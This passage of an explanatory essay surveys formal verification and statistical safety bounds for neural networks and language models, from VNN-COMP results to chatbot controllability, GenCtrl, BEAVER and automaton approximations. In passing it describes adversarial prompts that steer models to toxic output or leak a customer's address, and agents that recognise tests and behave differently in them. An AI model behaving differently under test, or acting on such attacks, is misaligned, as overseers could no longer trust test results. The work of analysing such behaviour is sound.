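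Random testing gives a weaker assurance. If 14,000 states drawn at random from the supposedly safe region are all safe, a tester can be 99.9999% confident that less than 0.1% of the region is unsafe. This may be enough if the system would reach an unsafe state only by chance, but not if an attacker is searching for one.

Recent work has not removed these limits. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as data-intensive and as having difficulty with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) widens the range of tasks that the theory covers, but does not reduce the computation that high-dimensional systems require. Learned value functions are useful for drones and cars, which are usually modeled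 with a few dozen state variables at most, but they are not close to covering a language model's internal state.

### Following a set through a network

An analyst can bound a network's possible outputs without using a grid, by passing a whole set of inputs through the network one layer at a time and keeping an over-approximation of the result after each layer.

The simplest version tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Take the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so these interval bounds put y between 0 and 2. But y equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. The bounds are too loose because they allow both units to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 fixes this. The second unit outputs 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and the first outputs 0 when x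 is between −1 and 0. In each case the other unit's output lies between 0 and 1, which gives the exact range of y, from 0 to 1.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a unit receives a value z that can be anywhere between a negative number a and a positive number b. Its output then lies below a straight line,

ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),

and above the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the analyst adds these bounds, the x terms cancel and y is at most 1, with no splitting at all.

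Other tools use *zonotopes*, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of a shared list of uncertain quantities, so they also capture when two values depend on the same input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that limiting the length of this list saves time but loses precision. It also discusses a theoretical result that if interval bounds are too loose for a network, there is a similar network for which they work well, although building it is likely to take exponential effort.

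### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are sometimes too loose to prove that a safe system is safe. For example, suppose a system has output y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2ReLU(x), again with x between −1 and 1, and is unsafe when y reaches 0.6. The true maximum of y is 0.5, at x = 0, so the system is safe. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1.5. With linear bounds, the first unit is at most 0.75(x + 1) and the second is at least αx, so y is at most 0.75 + (0.75 − 2α)x. The best choice, α = 0.375, gives a limit of 0.75. Both limits are above 0.6, so neither method proves that the system is safe.

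*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. Here the tool splits on whether the second unit is active. If x is at least 0, both units are active and y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. If x is below 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the linear bound on the first is 0.5(x + 1), which is also at most 0.5. Both cases are safe, so the whole system is safe.

If a case remains inconclusive, the tool splits it on another unit. Splitting on n units can produce 2ⁿ cases, exponential growth as expected for an NP-complete problem. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) also describes how to encode the case distinctions for a general-purpose solver. Each ReLU unit gets a switch variable, 0 for active and 1 for inactive, and linear inequalities force the unit to behave accordingly. The solver still has to search the combinations of switches,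 and the encoding requires known bounds on each unit's input.

A tool rarely needs to check all the cases. A unit that stays active, or stays inactive, for every input in the set needs no split, and a smaller set of inputs leaves fewer undecided units. The tool also drops a case as soon as the bounds it computes show that the case is safe. Verification difficulty therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify by adding undecided units without changing its outputs.

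### What the verification competition has measured

The best public record of how these methods perform is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the time limits for all the problems in a benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points if it proves the specification or finds a valid counterexample, gets 0 if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

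The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first of seven ranked tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in 2026, when there were 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Nearly a third of these problems came from a single benchmark, which uses one network with about 4,000 parameters. Without that benchmark, the share falls to 91%.

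SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much the splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, and it settled 1,551 problems, fewer than half as many as α,β-CROWN.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks of very different sizes, taken from the 2026 competition.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
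|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability certificate | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
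| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters clearly doesn't decide whether a proof succeeds, since the tool settled every problem on the largest network but left more than a third open on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems alter only a single pixel, which may leave few undecided units. No tool in the competition proved anything about the traffic sign networks, whose values are mostly restricted to −1 and 1. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple methods could already verify, so the shares for those networks understate how often verification succeeds on an ordinary image.

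Verification has become faster. The first attempts at the ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Another benchmark has 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, much like those in the proof of NP-completeness, and four tools solved them all. The time needed is still exponential in the worst case, but solving puzzles of this size no longer takes that long.

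The competition also shows that a sound method can have an unsound implementation. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties in 2026 for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN received one. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. However, ACT received penalties on other benchmarks, and a false proof on this one would rarely be detected because the proposers had excluded nearly every image with a known counterexample.

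Vibecheck came second with no penalties. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe produced it in two months, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If AI systems write more of the verifiers, people will need a way to check the verdicts independently. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof whenever it declares a specification safe.

### What a robustness proof covers

Current AI systems are far larger than these networks in parameter count alone. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGG16. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 13 million times as many as the competition's larger vision transformer. Most leading developers don't publish their models' sizes.

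The gap in what the proofs establish is harder to measure and probably matters more. Most of the image benchmarks test *local robustness*, meaning that a network gives a particular picture the same label however it is altered within a small limit. In the transformer benchmark, each of a picture's 3,072 colour values may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A single proof therefore covers 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different pictures, far more than anyone could test. But those are only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible pictures of that size, and the proof does not apply to a new photograph unless it is almost identical to the original.

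Local robustness is also unusually easy to specify. The analyst takes a picture with a known label and requires the network to keep that label when the picture changes slightly, so she never has to define what a cat looks like. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for specifying "this agent does not deceive its user". A deceptive answer that stays the same under every small change to the prompt would pass a robustness test.

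The benchmark closest to language model safety is safeNLP. Its networks classify sentences, either to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine or to spot medical queries for which a chatbot's advice could be harmful. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, used an existing language model to convert them to lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The verifier had to show that a small network with 128 hidden units classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

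Both a proof and a counterexample are weaker evidence about sentences than they seem. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it does not cover the language model that produced them, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A faster verifier would not fix these problems, because they come from using a box of points to represent sentences.

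Some specifications cover a whole range of operation. The ACAS Xu problems concern regions of the space of possible encounters between two aircraft, where five numbers describe each encounter. Other specifications require a network that predicts the size of a database query to give a larger answer for a larger query. These are closer to what a safety engineer wants, and they are possible because the networks have few inputs, each with a clear physical or mathematical meaning.

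### When the network controls a machine

The cases so far involve a network that processes one input and stops. In *closed-loop verification*, the network controls a physical system and its outputs affect its later inputs, so the analyst has to track the network and the system together over many steps.

Small errors can then grow quickly. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the controller always chooses u = −0.5x, which halves x at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, an interval calculation puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. The bounds grow by half at each step. After ten steps they allow x to be as large as 58, while the largest possible true value is about 0.001. This happens because the calculation ignores how u depends on x, so it includes cases in which u moves x away from zero. Verifying the controller by itself, however precisely, would not help, because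 the analyst has to track how its output depends on the state.

The shape used to enclose the reachable set also causes errors. A frictionless pendulum's position and velocity, suitably scaled, move in a circle. If the starting states fill a square and the analyst draws a new upright square around them after every eighth of a turn, the square becomes √2 times as wide each time. After one full turn, the true set is back where it started, but the computed set is 16 times as wide. After two turns, it is 256 times as wide. This growth, known as the wrapping effect, comes entirely from redrawing the square. Tools reduce it by using more flexible shapes, such as zonotopes that can rotate with the system, but these require more computation.

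These difficulties keep the test problems small. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for machines controlled by neural networks. The problems in this category range from a pendulum with two state variables to a quadrotor with twelve, and typically cover seconds of simulated time. An AI agent may take thousands of steps in an afternoon, in an environment with far more than twelve variables.

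A certificate can avoid the accumulation of errors because it requires checking only one step. In the example with u = −0.5x, let W = x². One step reduces W to a quarter of its previous value, whatever x is, so W keeps shrinking and the analyst never has to follow a path. Engineers call such a W a *Lyapunov function*. A similar argument establishes the trapping region in the Lorenz system.

The drone controller in the table comes with a learned function of this kind. α,β-CROWN proved the condition in 68 regions of the state space and found counterexamples in 12. Ladner and colleagues also include a benchmark called cersyve, which contains learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate must exclude the states that break the safety constraints and mark out a region that the system never leaves. The verifier checks both conditions over the whole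 bounded state space. Of the 12 certificates, 6 passed and 6 failed, and three tools settled all of them.

This is the strongest kind of result in the competition because it covers behaviour over unlimited time. But the benchmark's drone dynamics are themselves a small neural network trained to imitate a two-dimensional quadrotor. The proof holds for that network, and applies to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

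### Transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention uses the *softmax* function, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, with the weight for a score s proportional to e^s. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) notes that softmax and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use, cannot be encoded exactly in linear arithmetic. A verifier must therefore use bounds for them, which makes it sound but not complete.

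*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest possible upper bound on the weighted average of the tokens' values when the verifier knows only an interval for each attention score. Raising a token's score increases the average if that token's value is above the average, and lowers it if the value is below. The average is therefore largest when the tokens with high values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. With 1,000 tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of extreme scores, but after sorting the tokens by value, the verifier has to try only about 1,000 cutoffs between the two groups.

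For example, suppose three tokens have the values 10, 4 and 0, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Raising only the first score from 0 to 1 gives an average of 6.6, and raising the first two gives 5.9, so the average can be at most 6.6. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. A tighter bound requires knowing how the scores depend on one another, the same kind of information that interval bounds lost in y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They tested the method on attention models that classify small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects.

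It is hard to tell whether a failed proof reflects a real weakness or a loose bound without an exact answer for comparison. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* deals with this by also attacking the network. If a verifier proves a claim for all changes up to 0.02 and an attack succeeds at 0.05, the true limit lies between the two. The gap between them is the most that a better verifier could gain.

The transformers in these tests are tiny. The two in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads each, and they label only about 60% of pictures correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation to make verification easier. Another benchmark contains image-generating networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, including vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 problems. However, those networks have only five inputs, and the specifications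 let each input vary within a small range. A language model's prompt can contain many thousands of tokens, and the user may change all of them. The NeuralSAT team has begun to work on language models. *ZonoGPT*, its September 2026 paper, is described in its subtitle as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

### Whether the trend closes the gap

The competition's results give little reason to expect that these methods will catch up with frontier models on their present course. VGG16 has been its largest network since 2022, and its vision transformers date from 2023. Tools now solve more problems on those networks, and faster, but the networks have not grown. The six-hour limit and the modest hardware partly explain this. A company could afford much more computing power, but in the worst case each further undecided unit doubles the work, so a thousand times as much computing power would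 handle only ten more undecided units.

Developers could instead train networks to be easy to verify. *Certified training* does this by penalising a network if its bounds are loose. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen tested six image classifiers trained this way, with 10,000 pictures each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. α,β-CROWN gave a definite result in 95% of cases. But for one pair of networks, widening the layers raised timeouts from 658 to 1,433, while for another pair it made no real difference.

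Certified training also lowers accuracy. The most accurate of the six networks labelled 85% of pictures from a ten-class data set correctly, where ordinary networks exceed 95%, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on only 60%. When the permitted change was four times as large, or 8 steps on the scale of 256, the best network labelled only 58% correctly and was proven both correct and robust on about 35%. A developer who accepted a similar loss in a language model would have a much less capable product than competitors who did not, and the proof would still cover only small changes to known inputs.

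## Whether measuring only outputs keeps the analysis meaningful

A safety analyst may care only about a network's outputs, not its billions of internal values. To find out whether a chatbot insults its users, she needs one toxicity score for each reply, or just a verdict of acceptable or not. Set propagation has to bound every layer before it can bound the output. Several research groups instead treat the model as a box that turns text into text, and ask which values of a few output attributes it can produce. The computation required need not grow with the model, so this approach looks like a good answer to sceptics who expect the analysis to become unmanageable.

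But the analyst still has to choose which inputs to cover and how to score a text, and much of the difficulty shifts to those choices.

### Steering within a space of meanings

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply controllability to chatbots. It uses meanings instead of texts because almost every possible sequence of tokens is gibberish. A classifier sorts sentences into groups, each of which is one meaning. "The bill is due on Friday" and "Payment must arrive by Friday" have the same meaning if the classifier puts them in the same group. A sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the Internet.

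Random sampling makes every text reachable in principle, so Soatto and colleagues use a stricter definition. They call a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt leads to it almost certainly within a limited number of steps. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings, and that an adversary could steer it into any state, including a toxic one.

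This conclusion depends on a postulate that the model's step from one state to the next is effectively a bijection among meanings. In other words, every meaning follows from exactly one other, and a skilled user can find it. This comes close to assuming controllability. One of the paper's theorems gives a sufficient condition at the level of tokens: changing a single token of the context, with the others fixed, can produce every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each choice for that token would have to give a different next token, even if the text after it reads "The capital of France is". Real models are unlikely to meet this condition.

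Soatto and colleagues call the postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and say that testing it is not feasible today. Their experiments examine whether language models can classify complete sentences, and don't involve steering. The claim that an adversary can steer any well-trained chatbot anywhere therefore depends on an untested assumption.

Soatto and colleagues also consider how the designer can defend the chatbot by adding inputs to the conversation, such as a reminder to be polite. The adversary tries to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, while the designer tries to delay this as long as possible and change harmless replies as little as possible. They compare the task to steering a robot around obstacles, but don't expect to solve it for today's models without strong simplifications, such as linear dynamics. They warn that a filter that only blocks finished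 replies may act too late. They also argue that training on toxic text helps a chatbot recognise the states it should avoid.

### What ten tokens can reach

Bhargava and colleagues tested steering directly. They call a model *k-ε controllable* on a collection of starting texts and desired outputs if inputs of at most k tokens can produce the desired output in all but a fraction ε of cases. Their starting texts came from Wikipedia, and each desired output was a single token.

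In 5,000 cases, inputs of up to ten tokens made Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b each produce the article's actual next token over 97% of the time. All three are therefore k-ε controllable on this collection, with k = 10 and ε = 0.03. For the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after each passage, the success rate was at least 85%.

Most of these outputs were already fairly likely. Safety training is supposed to make harmful replies unlikely, so unlikely outputs matter more. When Bhargava and colleagues drew the desired tokens evenly from the model's whole ranking, from most to least likely, they reached 46% of them on Falcon-7b. Among the tokens they reached, the input length needed hardly depended on rank. Four or fewer input tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. If a developer finds that her model gives a harmful word a probability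 of one in a billion, that result covers only the contexts she measured, and a few extra tokens may make the word likely.

The remaining 54% are undecided, because failing to find an input doesn't prove that none exists. A safety proof has to show that no such input exists, and Bhargava and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single attention layer. The layer's output is a weighted average over the fixed text and the user's k tokens. They measure how far the output from the fixed text alone points away from the target. If this distance is greater than kγ, no k tokens can cancel it and the target is unreachable. The number γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the largest allowed size of a token's representation.

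This theorem covers every input of the given length and size, which a guarantee against attackers requires. But it applies to only one layer, and a model may have dozens. Also, γ contains a factor e^α, where α grows with the weights and the token representations. If α is 10, that factor is about 22,000, so the threshold can easily be too high to exclude anything. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to complete transformer blocks, and they leave longer outputs and models with tools to later work.

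### A guarantee from random dialogues

Cheng and colleagues replace the search for inputs with random sampling. To use GenCtrl, an analyst chooses a distribution of opening texts, a distribution of user inputs, a number of turns and a *readout map*, which turns a reply into a score. For each sample, the program draws the inputs at random, runs the dialogue and scores the final reply.

Because a model's possible replies form a list, the exact scores it can reach on a continuous scale such as formality are separate points, and a finite test can't check every one. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the scale into bins and ask which bins the model reaches. With a tolerance of 0.1, a score between 0 and 1 needs ten bins. Categories such as "safe" and "unsafe" can serve as bins directly.

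The number of samples follows from a short calculation. If a reply lands in some bin with probability p, then m independent samples all miss that bin with probability (1 − p)^m. With N bins of at least that probability, the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the second term of their bound:

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p)).

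With at least m samples, the analyst can be confident at level 1 − δ that she has seen every bin with probability p or more. For two classes, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the second term is ln(0.025)/ln(0.99) ≈ 367.04, so 368 samples are enough. For p = 10⁻⁶, she needs about 3.7 million.

The formula for the number of dialogues doesn't include the model's size, the number of turns or the randomness of the replies. A model with a trillion parameters needs the same 368 dialogues as one with a billion, although each dialogue takes more compute to run. The reply to the sceptics succeeds completely on this point.

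However, with two classes, ordinary testing already provides this guarantee. If all 368 dialogues are safe, the chance of an unsafe reply in another dialogue of the same kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to the random tests of learned value functions, with their 14,000 safe states. Cheng and colleagues write that a target missing from the samples is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ, but this is too strong, because the theorem does not cover bins with a probability below p, and the model may still reach those.

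More detailed questions need many more samples. Five attributes with ten bins each give 100,000 combinations. These can't all have a probability of 1%, so p must be smaller, and with p = 10⁻⁵ the bound rises to about 1.45 million samples. Cheng and colleagues point out that real attributes often vary together, which reduces the number of combinations that matter. But they say the method still scales poorly for complex attributes at high precision, and they suggest using only two categories, safe and unsafe, as a workaround.

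A second bound covers controllability, which concerns many opening texts. The program estimates the reachable bins for each of k openings and keeps only the bins that appear for all of them. It needs

k ≥ ln(εδ_C)/ln(1 − α)

openings, where α is the share of openings that may fail to reach a bin, ε limits how much the result may wrongly include, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, k is 57. The reasoning is similar to before. A bin that fewer than 90% of openings reach has a chance of less than 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.0025, of appearing for all 57.

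Errors in the individual estimates also accumulate. If each of the 57 estimates held with 95% confidence, the overall confidence would be about 5%. Raising each to 99.95% brings the overall confidence to about 92%, but with ten bins and p = 0.01 this takes 986 dialogues per opening, or roughly 56,000 in all.

This calculation is useful to an operator who wants to steer the model, but it can mislead a safety analyst. It can exclude a bin from the controllable set because one opening failed to reach it, even if the other 56 reached it easily. A safety analyst should count every bin reached from any opening, not only those reached from all of them.

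### How well small models follow a request for formality

Cheng and colleagues asked three language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for stories with a specified formality score between 0 and 1. Another neural network scored the stories. After each reply, the program gave the model the requested and achieved scores and indicated whether the story was too formal or too informal. A bin of scores counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of openings.

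Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models covered the whole scale within five turns, and all leaned towards formal language. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. The first two gained more from five examples than from five turns of feedback, while SmolLM3-3B gained more from feedback. The replies also strongly overshot the target, even though the model was given both the target and its last score.

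A model can also cover the whole formality scale without matching the formality requested. In a test of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models reached more of the scale, but most of the improvement in accuracy came among the smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while choosing a score at random would give an average error of 0.33.

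Results varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and texts of a requested length. Image generators did worse. When Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best generator had a median error of about 3.5 objects. None of the generators reliably controlled an object's position. These failures weaken the common assumption that a prompt for the desired output must exist. They don't show that models are hard to misuse, since a person who wants a harmful reply usually doesn't need it to have an exact formality score.

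### Inputs that nobody draws at random

All of GenCtrl's guarantees depend on the distributions the analyst chose. Cheng and colleagues state clearly that the guarantees do not transfer to other inputs, openings or readout maps. They call their bounds "distribution-free" because the bounds hold for whatever distribution the analyst picks, but one set of tests does not cover every distribution.

This limitation matters most against attackers, because random testing measures only the average chance of an unsafe reply. Suppose exactly one ten-token string makes a model disclose a customer's address, and it always works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ such strings. An analyst who samples them uniformly at random will almost certainly miss it in 3.7 million samples, and will correctly conclude that the probability of disclosure is below one in a million. But an attacker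 who has the string will get the address every time. The experiments with Falcon and Llama suggest that strings with such large effects are common, at least for single tokens.

Drawing test inputs from known attacks helps, and Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as a future use of their method. The guarantee then covers attacks like those in the collection, occurring in the same proportions, but not new kinds of attack.

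A capable agent can encounter inputs outside the tested distribution even without an attacker, because it chooses which pages to open and which files to write, and so determines much of its own later input. If it can also recognise a test and behaves differently in one, clean test runs are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Scale is a problem even with honest users, because a service that answers a billion prompts a day could produce up to 1,000 unsafe replies daily at a rate of one in a million.

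A limit on how much the model's behaviour can change with each small change to the prompt would connect the average to the worst case. Suppose changing one token could alter the probability of an unsafe reply by at most 0.001. If that probability were zero for one prompt, it would be at most 1% for every prompt within ten token changes. But Cheng and colleagues note that nobody can verify such limits for a model whose workings are hidden. Developers could train a model to obey one, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weakens the sharp, selective attention that gives transformers their abilities, and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss. The committees of agents changed their recommendations after a harmless rewording, which also suggests that ordinary models have no useful limit of this kind.

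### Certain bounds for one prompt at a time

Sampling always leaves a chance that the samples are unrepresentative. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) removes that uncertainty for individual prompts by exploring the model's possible responses as a tree. Each branch is a token, with a probability given by the model. The program repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished response and checks every finished one against a fixed rule, called an oracle.

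Suppose a model begins its reply with "No" 60% of the time, "Yes" 30% and something else 10%. It then stops with probability 0.9 after "No" and 0.5 after "Yes". The oracle accepts "No" and rejects "Yes". Three runs of the model then show that at least 54% of responses are acceptable and at least 15% are not, so the true acceptable share lies between 54% and 85%, with no confidence level involved. Further exploration can only narrow this range.

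There are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible responses of 32 tokens, but most have a negligible probability. The probabilities of all responses of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. The program therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs of the model to extend every partial response above that threshold. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method of exploring the tree can do this in fewer runs.

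The experiments tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three properties. The privacy oracle flags responses that contain any of 3,294 e-mail addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron, the code oracle applies rules that detect insecure C and C++, and the toxicity oracle is a neural classifier. Responses could have at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other two. Each property had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke violations. A prompt counted as *risky* if the lower bound on the model's violation rate was above 10%, *safe* if the upper bound was at most 10%, and *open* otherwise.

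| Model | Average bounds on non-toxic share | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68–91% | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3–32% | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4–39% | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57–79% | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2–24% | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

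Model size again did not predict difficulty, since the largest model had the fewest unresolved code prompts. Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, the program identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that adds up the probabilities of randomly sampled responses, while running the models less than a quarter as often.

The method is much better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A prompt counts as safe even if one reply in ten breaks the rule, which would be unacceptable in most products. To prove that violations are rarer than one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability, but on toxicity it left 21% to 39% unresolved on average. To save work, it also discards up to 1% of the probability each time it extends a response, and counts this as unresolved. This keeps the bounds correct but usually makes it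 impossible to prove a rate below one in a million.

Response length is an even greater obstacle. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 3%. At 1,000 tokens that falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶, and exploring the most likely responses first no longer helps. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the problem grows with length and name longer responses as the next step. Their bounds also hold only for sampling at temperature 1 and require the model's token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

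Each proof covers one prompt, and there are 10⁴⁷ possible ways to add ten tokens, too many to repeat the proof for every resulting prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sample again, from the prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. The corresponding minimums are 27% for code and 14% for toxicity. The analysis of each response is exact, but extending the results to other prompts has the same limitation as GenCtrl. This matters little for a finding of risk, because an attacker can use any of the risky prompts they found, but a finding of safety would not cover prompts outside the distribution.

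### Very small probabilities of harm

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also take one prompt at a time, and look for harmful responses that random sampling would almost never find. Adding up the probabilities of those responses gives a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability of harm. Their upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and holds with 95% confidence.

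The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-4, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Most of the oracles search for listed words. For each setting, the methods could generate only about 1,000 tokens in total, which in some cases meant about a dozen responses. Sampling usually found no harm, so its lower bound was zero and its upper bound was between 4% and 28%. The lower bounds that hold with certainty were mostly above zero but extremely small, from less than 10⁻³⁹ to about 10⁻⁶.

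The models could choose only among their 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, so most texts had a probability of exactly zero. Even a tiny positive bound therefore proves that harmful text is still reachable, but it is little help in estimating how often harm occurs. For one prompt, sampling found harm in 8.6% of responses, with a confidence interval of 2.4% to 20.7%, while the certain lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The interval's lower end is almost six million times higher than that bound.

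Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. They ran their own version of a lower-bound method with the same computing budget as the method they propose, and it identified fewer risky prompts and no safe ones. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their work from single prompts to distributions of prompts.

### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

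An analyst could replace the model with a simpler one that she can analyse completely, instead of exploring responses one at a time. Agarwal and colleagues propose *weighted automata*, which have a finite number of states and assign each text a number by combining the weights of the transitions between states. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

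To build an automaton from a model's outputs, the analyst makes a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. For example, a model that writes the letter a with probability ½ at each step, and otherwise stops, produces n letters with probability (½)ⁿ⁺¹. Each row of its table is half the row above it, so the table has rank 1 and an automaton with one state reproduces the model exactly. In general, a table of rank r gives an automaton with r states. If the rank is too high, the analyst can approximate the table with one of lower rank, which introduces some error.

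The table quickly becomes too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of just two tokens need about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The theory covers a one-layer transformer. Agarwal and colleagues write that the table's exponential growth has kept them from testing the theory on real models. They therefore have no measured bounds for any model or safety property.

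They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts, so the test has the same problem with length. Passing it would not exclude rare harm either. Their measure of difference adds up the gaps in probability over all texts. Two distributions that differ by 0.01 on this measure can differ by 0.005 in the probability of producing an unsafe text, so the automaton might never produce one while the model does so once in 200 replies.

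### Who judges the output

Every bound in this section covers only what a judge counts as harmful, and real judges tend to miss particular kinds of harm. A toxicity classifier may pass a polite message that contains a customer's address, and a list of forbidden words may pass a dangerous answer in Finnish. The bound leaves out any kind of harm that the judge never detects, and attackers have good reason to look for it. Random errors matter much less. A judge that missed a random 5% of harmful replies would hardly affect the results, since harm would be only about 5% more common than measured.

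Wadhwa and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure, so every evaluation has to use a simpler rule, and the guarantee holds only relative to that rule. They add, fairly, that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same rules, so testing has this weakness too. Soatto and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. If half of the people who read a sentence find it toxic and the other half don't, the boundary the controller is supposed to respect is unclear.

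The analyst also has to decide which output to judge. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people often read those steps to judge whether a model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled intermediate steps from two models and computed bounds for the answers that could follow. When the steps contained code that passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

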